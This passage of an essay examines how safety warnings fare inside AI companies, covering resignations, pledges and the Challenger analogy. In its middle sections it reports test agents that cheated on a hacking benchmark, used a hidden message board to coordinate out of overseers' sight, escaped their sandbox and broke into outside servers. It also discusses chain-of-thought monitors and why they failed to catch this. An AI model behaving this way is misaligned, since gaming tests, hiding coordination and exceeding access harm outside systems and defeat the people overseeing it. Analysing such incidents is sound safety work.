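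Writing a norm doesn't protect its authors much either. The paper's first two authors, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and another author, Jasmine Wang, later joined OpenAI, which fired all three around the start of October 2026. They had been raising concerns about monitorability, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. Korbak said his managers objected to how he communicated with METR, which he described as part of his job. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals weren't about raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right.

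The norm survived their departure. Daniel Kokotajlo had urged Pachocki in September to lead work on an industry-wide standard, and by the end of that month Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI later suggested, in a proposal for shared standards, that companies should have to meet criteria centred on monitorability before their models cross a first capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, a Greek report from December 2026. This requirement would go further than the 2025 paper, but OpenAI did not say how anyone would enforce it.

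### Publishing safety results at release

By 2025, the largest companies usually published a system card when they released an important model. xAI released Grok 4 on July 9 of that year without one. The following week Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on safety at OpenAI, criticised xAI on X. He wrote that he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor, but he called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible and objected to the missing card. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, answered that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI had not made the results public.

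xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* is dated August 20, six weeks after the launch. It covers misuse, undesirable tendencies such as deception, and knowledge that could help someone build weapons. The company also published cards for Grok 4 Fast that September and Grok 4.1 in November, so it did more than patch one embarrassing gap.

Barak had no authority at xAI and objected after the release, so at most he influenced the publication of the card. xAI was also under other pressure to publish it. The company had signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice at the end of July, and it published its overdue risk management framework on the same day as the Grok 4 card. Researchers at other companies had also criticised xAI. Barak's post probably made the omission harder to ignore, but even without the post, xAI might well have published the card that summer.

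Barak's own employer, OpenAI, had a mixed record. It had published GPT-4o's scorecard almost three months after launch, about twice as long as xAI took with Grok 4. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. That month it also promised to keep publishing its Preparedness findings with each "frontier" release, which leaves OpenAI to decide which models qualify. Barak could appeal to a widely shared expectation, but companies had not agreed on how soon a card should appear or which models need one.

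### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic made a much firmer promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. If a model's capabilities outgrew the safeguards the policy required, Anthropic would pause training or delay deployment until the safeguards caught up. An employee who wanted to stop could point to that text, and anyone who wanted to continue had to show that the safeguards were ready.

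Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed this pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In place of the pledge, the company committed to publishing Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap that sets out its safety goals.

Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because less careful companies would set the pace of development and the one that paused would be less able to do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, but it hoped then that other companies and governments would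 adopt similar limits. By 2026, it thought too few had.

The argument is reasonable for a company that is more careful than its rivals, but every company can believe that about itself. Before the change, Stelling and colleagues warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the industry. They also complained that companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, though Anthropic did give its reasons.

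Holden Karnofsky, who works on AI risk at Anthropic, led the rewrite. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that he had pushed for the change for about a year and took significant responsibility for it. He thought some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. He pointed out that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, including if competitors did not follow similar rules. However, he accepted that the company had let people see the pledge as more binding than it was.

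If Karnofsky's account is right, this is one of the clearer cases of an employee persuading a company to change its policy, and the change loosened a rule. He isn't a typical employee, though, since he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Executives also had their own reasons to like his proposal, because it removed a constraint that was about to become burdensome.

Public dissent from Anthropic's safety staff over version 3.0 is hard to find. Many may have agreed with Karnofsky, and those who didn't may have argued internally or decided that they couldn't change the outcome.

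Anthropic has still slowed down since then. According to InfoCom, it suspended some RL environments in the summer and also delayed pretraining new models by six weeks, a decision it said was unrelated to any security incident. So the company can pause without a pledge, but an employee who wants a pause now has to argue that it is worth falling behind competitors.

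## Warnings that were raised and not acted on

An employee who argues for more caution needs someone with formal authority to act. In 2026, two OpenAI employees sent the company's top executives a written warning about how it tested its models. By their account nothing changed, and months later models it was testing broke into another company's servers.

### The monitoring emails

The New York Times first reported in late September that OpenAI employees had warned in writing that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models while testing what they could do. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Business Standard carried the opening of the story as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), and DT Next carried a fuller version.

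The Times saw the messages, so this warning is better documented than most. The claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards comes only from the two employees, who spoke anonymously. The Times doesn't name the executives who replied, date the emails or describe what the employees wanted done. Employees told the paper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, but that doesn't show that either man answered the emails. The Times disclosed in the story that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

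Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He said it recognised "a need to move faster" on its security practices. He neither confirmed nor denied the exchange in the remarks the Times printed.

The employees objected in writing before the attack. They apparently had no power to stop the tests, and by their account their objections changed nothing. When a warning fails, the fourth of the earlier questions also has to shift from what else could explain a change to whether following the warning would have made a difference.

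### What staff saw before the attack

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of what happened. Many of the models ran in sandboxes with no internet access, but they could fetch software packages from Artifactory, a server inside the company. Agents (copies of a model working through tasks on their own) found that they could leave files there for one another and used the server as a message board. Artifactory could reach the internet, and the agents got it to send requests for them.

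Some OpenAI staff noticed some of the warning signs well before the Hugging Face breach. The table combines the company's account with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which covers the longer technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used the message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal team observed both |
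| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to Artifactory | On-call staff traced an alert to the message board and let the test continue |
| July 4–8 | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed |
| July 8–13 | Set up a new message board, got back onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Nobody stopped the tests |
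| July 19–20 | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | Staff investigated an alert, began stopping the tests and made the connection to Hugging Face |

The agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They searched outside systems for answers, ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, and downloaded four private code repositories.

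OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. On-call staff had traced an alert to the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen an agent using it in May. When the security team rebuilt the server, it wiped the board as a side effect. The team closed the routes it knew about, but the agents found others within days.

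OpenAI has admitted that it responded too late. It wrote in its technical report, as quoted by Axios, that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post published the same day, it wrote that they "should have", which is a more serious admission.

OpenAI is also the main source on its own missed warnings. It asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune (2026). That period includes the attack on Hugging Face, but not the sighting in May, the alert in June or the opening of the July 5 incident.

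### Whether better monitoring would have prevented it

OpenAI's own account gives the two employees considerable support. The company already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, and it ran them on many of its large training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

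That estimate probably overstates how well the monitors would have worked when the employees wrote, because OpenAI later used what it learned from the attack to make them better at catching this kind of behaviour. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June the on-call staff got an alert, found the message board and let the test continue.

It is also unclear whether the emails concerned the models involved in the July attack. An internal research model did most of the damage, and OpenAI began training that group of models only in May and June. If the employees wrote months before the attack, they may have had earlier models in mind. OpenAI never intended to release the research model, so the executives' deadline presumably applied to something else. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, and a general gap in monitoring would have affected any model under test.

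Other precautions might also have worked. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Removing them, or training the models to give up safely, could have taken away much of the reason to cheat. OpenAI later found that running a model with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make it over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in these tests.

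Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped tests and attacked outside systems. No similar email has surfaced from those companies, which suggests that such incidents can happen without an ignored warning from staff, though a warning could have stayed private.

My best guess is that monitoring would have prevented the attack if OpenAI had also required someone to stop a test after a serious alert. Without that requirement, on-call staff might have explained away one more alert. Monitoring was at least feasible. By August 26, less than six weeks after connecting its agents to the attack, OpenAI required chain-of-thought monitoring for every test in which a model as capable as Sol used tools. This suggests that monitoring had been a low priority before the attack rather than too difficult.

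### Concerns that nobody raises

The two employees sent their emails, but people in many organisations keep quiet about problems that they and their colleagues can all see. *Organizational Silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000), a theoretical article with no sample, tries to explain why. It argues that silence becomes a shared habit when employees believe that speaking up is pointless or dangerous, and that managers encourage this belief when they dislike bad news, assume that employees only look after themselves, or treat disagreement as a sign of trouble.

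Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% said that they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Many feared being seen as complainers or troublemakers. The figure doesn't show how often people keep quiet, since a single occasion was enough to be counted, and the interviewees weren't AI researchers.

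The executives' answer to the emails would have taught the employees, and probably any colleague who heard about it, that objecting was pointless. Outsiders had a similar experience. In July the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems, and Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that Hacktron's researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. An employee who gets a reply like that has to keep working with the same executive, while a security firm can publish its findings or go to another customer.

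After OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, the three researchers wrote in a letter published on October 8 that abrupt dismissals such as theirs were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized" (*Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of 'chilling' safety efforts*, The Straits Times). OpenAI attributed the firings to the researchers' handling of sensitive information.

*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much with outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Colleagues who believe him have most reason to be careful about talking to outsiders such as METR, who can tell the public what they find, while those who believe OpenAI may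 just check the rules more often.

OpenAI could allow a rough test of the claim of a chilling effect by publishing how many concerns staff raised through its internal channels in the months before and after the firings. A sharp fall would support the researchers' claim, unless there were also fewer problems to report.

### Warnings that reach the wrong person

A warning can also go unheeded because the person who receives it believes it but has no power over the decision. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI in industry, often on fairness. They found that this work was commonly left undone because it was unclear whose job it was. Companies also tended to act only after outside pressure, for example from the press.

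Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) studied software engineers more generally in *It's about power*, using 115 survey responses and 21 interviews. The engineers' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist at all. Many could identify a problem but couldn't get it fixed. Some worried about losing their income or their right to stay in the country, and others found that their company had no incentive to change. Widder and colleagues conclude that training engineers to recognise ethical problems won't help much unless they also gain the power to resolve them.

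Neither study measures how often companies ignore frontier safety researchers, and comparable studies of those researchers are hard to find. A safety researcher with rare skills can probably object at less personal risk than an engineer on a temporary visa. But the researcher may be asking to delay the company's most important product, while a fairness team may only want to change one feature.

In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed the agents' behaviour, but the leaders who could have connected it to the July outage didn't hear about it. This looks like the problem Rakova and colleagues describe. Afterwards OpenAI promised clearer rules for when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop or restart a run. Presumably staff had been unsure about some of this before.

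Personal contacts can get a warning through when an official channel is unresponsive. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a security research non-profit, reported a flaw that would give access to a ChatGPT user's private chats on a compromised device. Patrick Wardle of the foundation told the Times that the report languished in OpenAI's official programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded and got it to the right engineers. The informal route helped here, but a newcomer with the same evidence and no friends at OpenAI might have waited much longer.

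### Challenger and the burden of proof

The engineers who objected to launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 reached people who could stop it. They worked for Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets. On the evening of January 27, they told NASA by telephone that the next morning would be too cold to launch. Rubber rings sealed the joints of each booster, and cold rubber is slower to close a gap. The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) describes the discussion in detail.

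Thiokol first recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. That flight also had the worst leakage of hot gas past a ring. NASA managers objected that gas had leaked on a flight at 75°F as well, so the data didn't clearly show that cold was the cause. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, answered that the leak on the colder flight had left much blacker soot. When NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

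Thiokol then asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers, and Thiokol told NASA it now supported the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

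Boisjoly told the commission that the engineers had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe, whereas in an ordinary review they would have had to show that it was safe. Lund described the change in much the same way.

Suppose engineers estimate that a launch has a 20% chance of disaster. If a launch can go ahead only when the chance is below 1%, this one must stop. If the engineers must first show that disaster is more likely than not, the launch can go ahead. The decision can change in this way even when nobody doubts the engineers' honesty or hides their evidence.

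At OpenAI, the decision of June 27 is the closest parallel. The on-call staff knew that the agents were communicating through a channel nobody had approved, but they let the test continue because they saw no sufficient reason to stop it. After the attack, the company introduced an alert procedure that reverses this standard for the most severe alerts, so that doubt is enough to pause a run. The emails are a weaker parallel because, as the Times describes it, the executives cited the schedule and didn't ask for better evidence.

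*The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 1996) gives a less familiar explanation of why NASA went ahead with the launch. Earlier shuttles had come back safely with damaged O-rings, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Something similar could have happened at OpenAI. When the June alert came, agents had been using the message board for more than six weeks without any known attack on another company. But nobody has published the on-call staff's reasoning, so this is only a possibility.

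#### Vague evidence and fixed dates

Boisjoly's difficulty in giving a number is also common in less dramatic settings. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed about two dozen technology workers responsible for bringing AI ethics into product development. The workers struggled because their companies rewarded progress on metrics, and ethical harm is hard to quantify. OpenAI's testers had the same problem in April 2025, when good user scores outweighed their feeling that a GPT-4o update was slightly off.

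The workers also found it hard to get attention in companies organised around product launches. A concern raised early seems speculative, and by the time the evidence is good, the company has set a launch date. Some of OpenAI's safety staff found this with GPT-4o in 2024. Frequent reorganisations made the problem worse because workers lost colleagues who trusted them and knew about their concerns. Ali and colleagues concluded that individuals who raised ethical issues took a considerable personal risk.

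Requiring numbers is sometimes reasonable. Newspapers and commissions of inquiry report on ignored warnings that came true, while mistaken ones are forgotten. As in the case of the GPT-4o testers, outsiders don't know how many false alarms the executives had heard before they answered the two emails.

But a tight schedule can also leave no time to quantify a risk. Boisjoly had no test data that would have settled the question for such a cold morning, and one evening was too short to get any.

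### Agreed to and then delayed

Thiokol's managers had heard about the problem with the O-rings long before the telephone call. Boisjoly warned them in a July 1985 memo that a failure could cost lives, and the company set up a team to work on the seals the following month. In October, Robert Ebeling, who was part of that effort, wrote a memo that began "HELP!" and complained of constant delays. Challenger launched less than four months later with the old seals.

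A concern can be harder to take to a more senior manager when a team is said to be working on it than when it has been refused, because the employee has less to complain about. Two OpenAI employees told the Times that workers had spent months raising concerns about testing, and had also asked about weaknesses in software the company used to manage day-to-day safety. They said OpenAI brushed these questions aside or acted too slowly each time.

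It is hard to judge whether a company acted too slowly on a warning without knowing what it agreed to do and by when. The most useful records would show who was responsible for the fix, which staff were assigned to it and the original deadline. If those staff were repeatedly moved to a product launch, that would be good evidence that management had agreed to the fix without giving it any priority.

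### Sworn testimony about a safety review

Safety staff may have no chance to raise a warning if the company skips the review where they would raise it. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described such an attempt in a video deposition played in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman. She said Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, relaying a report by The Verge).

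Murati was under oath and had been one of the company's most senior executives, so her testimony is stronger evidence than an anonymous complaint. But she was describing a false statement about a legal clearance, which doesn't prove that the model was released without a review. She also wasn't a neutral witness. She runs a competing AI company, and in the same testimony she said that Altman had "undermined" her, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

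Musk's lawyer Steven Molo made the broader claim that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo asked David Schizer, an expert on non-profit governance paid by Musk's side, to assume this was true and give his opinion. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion about what boards should do is not evidence that Altman did what Molo alleged.

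Natasha McCauley, who left OpenAI's board in November 2023, testified that she and other directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. The board could oversee the company only if its leaders kept it informed. If McCauley is right, a safety researcher's warning could have reached the chief executive without reaching the board, which had the power to overrule him.

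The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Murati's account was accurate. The best people to ask would be the lawyers she mentioned and anyone who has the safety board's records for that model.

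## Resignations, from the Superalignment team to 2026

An employee whose warnings have no effect can keep objecting or leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called these responses voice and exit, and asked how each affects an organisation that is getting worse.

Hirschman thought people's objections usually carry more weight when they might leave. Suppose a researcher wants a delay that would cost the company $2 million, and losing her would cost it $5 million. If her manager sees a 20% chance that she would resign over a refusal, refusing would cost the company $1 million on average, so he refuses. If he sees a 60% chance, refusing would cost $3 million on average, so the delay is cheaper. Once she has resigned, the company has already lost the $5 million and he has no reason to grant the delay. The threat also fails if he wants her to leave.

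Exit can weaken voice too, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad even as it lost cargo to lorries. The state covered its losses, and the customers who would have complained most forcefully had already switched. Loyalty helps, in his account, because people who feel attached to an organisation argue for longer before leaving.

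He also saw that some exits are incomplete. A customer who stops buying a bad car no longer has to deal with it, but a researcher who leaves an AI company is still affected by what it builds. That gives people who resign a reason to keep objecting from outside.

Management learns little from a departure unless the person explains it. In *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies*, Sukheja reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks people who join because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. Amodei claims that after a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in telling this story, and he doesn't name a practice that spread this way, but companies competing for scarce researchers would plausibly listen.

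### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who had helped invent the training method that made chatbots useful.

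People often remember the promise as larger than it was. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, for example, describes it as 20% of OpenAI's computing resources. But the promise covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023, so the amount would not increase as OpenAI grew. If OpenAI had 100 units then and later grew to 500, the team's 20 units would be 4% of the total. The announcement also left unclear how much of this the team would get each year, so a team that received very little in its first year would have had trouble proving that OpenAI had broken the promise.

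The Superalignment team apparently received very little computing power. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for more processors and that its allocation never came close to 20%. Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, later listed this among the signs that safety staff were losing influence at the company.

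The team had also lost much of its protection at the top. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, fired Sam Altman as chief executive, but Altman returned within days. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that Sutskever then largely disappeared from view. Neel Nanda's account of DeepMind, where junior safety staff depend on a few senior people to deal with the rest of the company, suggests why Sutskever's absence would hurt the team.

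On May 14, 2024, the day after OpenAI presented GPT-4o, Sutskever announced that he was leaving. He made no complaint and said he was confident that the company would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that was safe and beneficial. Leike resigned at almost the same time and explained why on May 17. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time, and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, he said, and had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research. He thought the company should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security and monitoring.

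Altman replied the same day, saying that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. In a longer post the next day, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, defended OpenAI's safety record and wrote that it would be fine if meeting their safety bar delayed releases. They didn't say how much computing power the team had received.

OpenAI dissolved the team that week and folded its work into other research groups. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May.

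### Who was left to object

Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI's AGI safety staff fell from about 30 people to about 16 during 2024. Departures like these can weaken safety researchers' influence within a company. A loss of this size is serious in itself, but its effect on that influence depends on who left.

Suppose 15 of the original 30 would have signed a written objection to a risky launch. If willing and unwilling people had left at the same rate, about eight willing signers would have remained. If 12 of the 14 leavers had been willing, only three would have remained. The staff would have shrunk by 47% in both cases, but the number of willing signers would have fallen by 80% in the second.

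These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real ones. Kokotajlo's description is closer to the second case. He said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that people focused on AGI safety were "increasingly marginalized", and that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends on what the majority thinks. If so, each departure makes the remaining objectors seem a little more eccentric, which gives them another reason to leave.

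His account warrants caution. Kokotajlo had left in April, so by August he was estimating from outside. He couldn't speak to everyone's reasons, though he suspected that many shared his own. He counted the co-founder John Schulman, who wrote when he moved to Anthropic that he wasn't leaving for lack of support for alignment research. Kokotajlo also had friends who still worked on AGI safety at OpenAI, and some former Superalignment members had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

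More senior staff also left or changed roles. Obsolete reports that Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years, and that the company broke up his team. He cited limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. Lilian Weng, a safety lead, left in November. In July 2024, OpenAI had moved Aleksander Mądry, its head of preparedness, to work on reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any power. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had given up the post by April 2025 to do hands-on work on healthcare.

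Some of the people who left OpenAI stayed in the industry. Leike and Schulman joined Anthropic, which earlier OpenAI employees had founded after leaving. But a sympathetic expert at a competitor is of limited use to someone trying to influence OpenAI's next release.

### What changed at OpenAI afterwards

Four questions were in dispute around the time of the May resignations. Answers to the first three are in the table, and the fourth needs a longer explanation.

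| Matter | Objection before the decision? | Objector's formal authority | Did the outcome change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit agreements that banned criticism | Yes, Kokotajlo refused to sign one | None | Yes, OpenAI released most former staff |
| Oversight by the board | Yes, Leike complained about safety culture 11 days earlier | None, he had already resigned | Yes, though he had not publicly asked for a committee |
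| The 20% computing pledge | Yes, according to Fortune's sources | The team's leaders could ask for processors but apparently not allocate them | No |
| Speed of releases | Yes, staff complained about GPT-4o's schedule | None over launch dates | Not in any lasting way by April 2025 |

#### The exit agreements

OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. If they refused, they risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused when he left in April 2024, even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. The journalist Kelsey Piper described the terms in Vox on May 17, the day Leike published his complaints.

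Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Within about a week, the company told former employees that it was releasing them from their promise not to criticise it, unless the promise was mutual.

OpenAI acted so quickly mostly because of press coverage. It had asked people to sign these exit papers for years, and changed course within days of the story. But the story depended on people who had left, since few employees see the papers before they resign, and Kokotajlo's refusal to sign gave reporters an example of someone who had put a great deal of money at risk. Current staff also had a selfish reason to support him, because the same clause threatened their own shares. They rarely have such a reason to support a request to delay a launch.

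The reversal also required little of OpenAI, which gave up some control over its former employees but no computing power, and didn't have to delay any launches. Even so, it probably helped later critics more than anything else that came of the May departures, because people could now explain in public why they had left.

#### The board's safety committee

On May 28, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations to the board. According to Obsolete, its first members included Altman and other directors, along with Mądry, Weng, Schulman, the chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the head of security, Matt Knight. Having the chief executive on a committee meant to check the company's decisions was an obvious weakness. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that Altman had left the committee and that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it.

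Leike's resignation is a plausible reason for the timing, but OpenAI had others. The company said in the same announcement that it had begun training its next frontier model. Its directors were also still dealing with the failed attempt to remove Altman, in which a central issue had been whether the board could trust what he told it. OpenAI might have formed the committee anyway, with the departures bringing it forward by weeks or months.

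OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee still exists. It now has an independent chair and oversees leadership's release decisions under the Preparedness Framework. By April 2025, Pachocki and Knight were the only original staff members still in the same or similar roles, so the committee had lost three people who knew the safety work from the inside.

#### The computing pledge

The pledge ended with the team. A stronger promise might have survived, such as one that set a quarterly amount and named a person responsible for delivering it. Safety staff could then have shown a director exactly how much was missing. Instead, they had to argue about what the promise meant with the same leaders who were refusing the requests.

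It is harder to say whether the full amount would have produced better safety research. A team of a few dozen people may not have had enough good experiments to use all of it at once. But the team repeatedly asked for more, which suggests it was short of processors well before it would have run out of good experiments.

#### The speed of releases

Altman and Brockman had written that OpenAI could delay releases for safety. Nearly a year later, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut safety testing from months to days. A spokesperson suggested to Obsolete that this description wasn't very fair and that OpenAI's safety practices remained rigorous. Automated tests can save time without worsening the results, so days of testing in 2025 may have covered more than they would have in 2023. OpenAI nevertheless released Deep Research, a web-searching tool, weeks before publishing the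 tool's safety report.

Competition is the most likely reason the resignations didn't slow OpenAI down. A delay gives customers time to try another company's model. OpenAI faced that pressure every month, while resigning let Leike put pressure on the company only once. The larger delays of 2026 came after OpenAI's models had attacked other companies.

### The resignations of 2026

On February 9, 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, announced that he was leaving, partly to write poetry. In his letter, he wrote that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let one's values govern one's actions, including at Anthropic, where people constantly face pressure "to set aside what matters most". He named no decision. A partisan blog post by armageddonprose, *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research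 Team’ Resigns*, quotes the letter and presents it as a complaint that Anthropic put competition ahead of safety, but Sharma didn't write that in the quoted passage.

An OpenAI researcher also left that week over ethical concerns, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*. The researcher was apparently Zoë Hitzig, an economist, who wrote in the New York Times that she had resigned over advertising in ChatGPT. She feared that OpenAI would be tempted to use people's intimate conversations with ChatGPT to manipulate them. Her complaint was far more specific than Sharma's, though it concerned OpenAI's business model rather than a dangerous capability.

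Neither Sharma's departure from Anthropic nor Hitzig's from OpenAI seems to have changed a decision. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause two weeks after Sharma's letter, but Holden Karnofsky had been pushing for that change for about a year, and Sharma gave management nothing specific to reconsider. OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team the same week Hitzig left. Some colleagues shared the general worry. Hieu Pham, who worked at OpenAI, wrote that he finally felt "the existential threat that AI is posing".

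#### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon's resignation reached the most people, though he didn't work on safety. Coxon, who was 27, had worked on pretraining, first at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, for three years in all, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). On September 8, 2026, he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself.

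He wrote that OpenAI staff had not fully grasped what was at stake. He thought Anthropic staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no competitor would be as careful (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

Coxon told Axios the next day that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but expected it to come under pressure to do so. He was also worried that models were becoming harder to monitor and could now detect when they were being tested. In another interview, relayed by The Irish Times, he said that the Hugging Face attack had added to his concerns, and that leaving had been "mostly a gradual emotional thing" until something snapped.

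Several colleagues publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. According to The Irish Times, one employee remarked in an internal chat that Coxon had "taken the group chat public" and thought this was good.

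More senior people had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023 (Fortune, 2026), but Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views. Recent news of the Hugging Face attack helped, as did the money he gave up. He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026), so he could say he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value.

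That argument is incomplete because he still held shares in OpenAI. In November, he called the shares "blood money" at Stanford University and said he liked money, which drew ridicule. A few days later, he promised to donate their full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

A second Fortune article (2026) complained that Coxon had frightened people without telling them what should happen next. He later became somewhat more definite. On October 5, he testified to the New York City Council that some kind of slowdown at the frontier might be necessary, according to news.at's *KI-Experte erneuert Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026). By November he wanted Anthropic to refuse to build AI that develops its own successors, and thought only political action would slow the companies down.

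His resignation also made some of the people who stayed more willing to object, which one would not expect from Hirschman's railway example. Within days, Amodei and Altman were calling for a slower pace. But Pachocki had made a similar call before Coxon's post, so the executives may have been moving in that direction anyway.

#### David Robinson and Shaya Zarkesh

When David Robinson left OpenAI in October, the company lost someone much closer to its release decisions. He had worked there for three and a half years and had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic, he wrote that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

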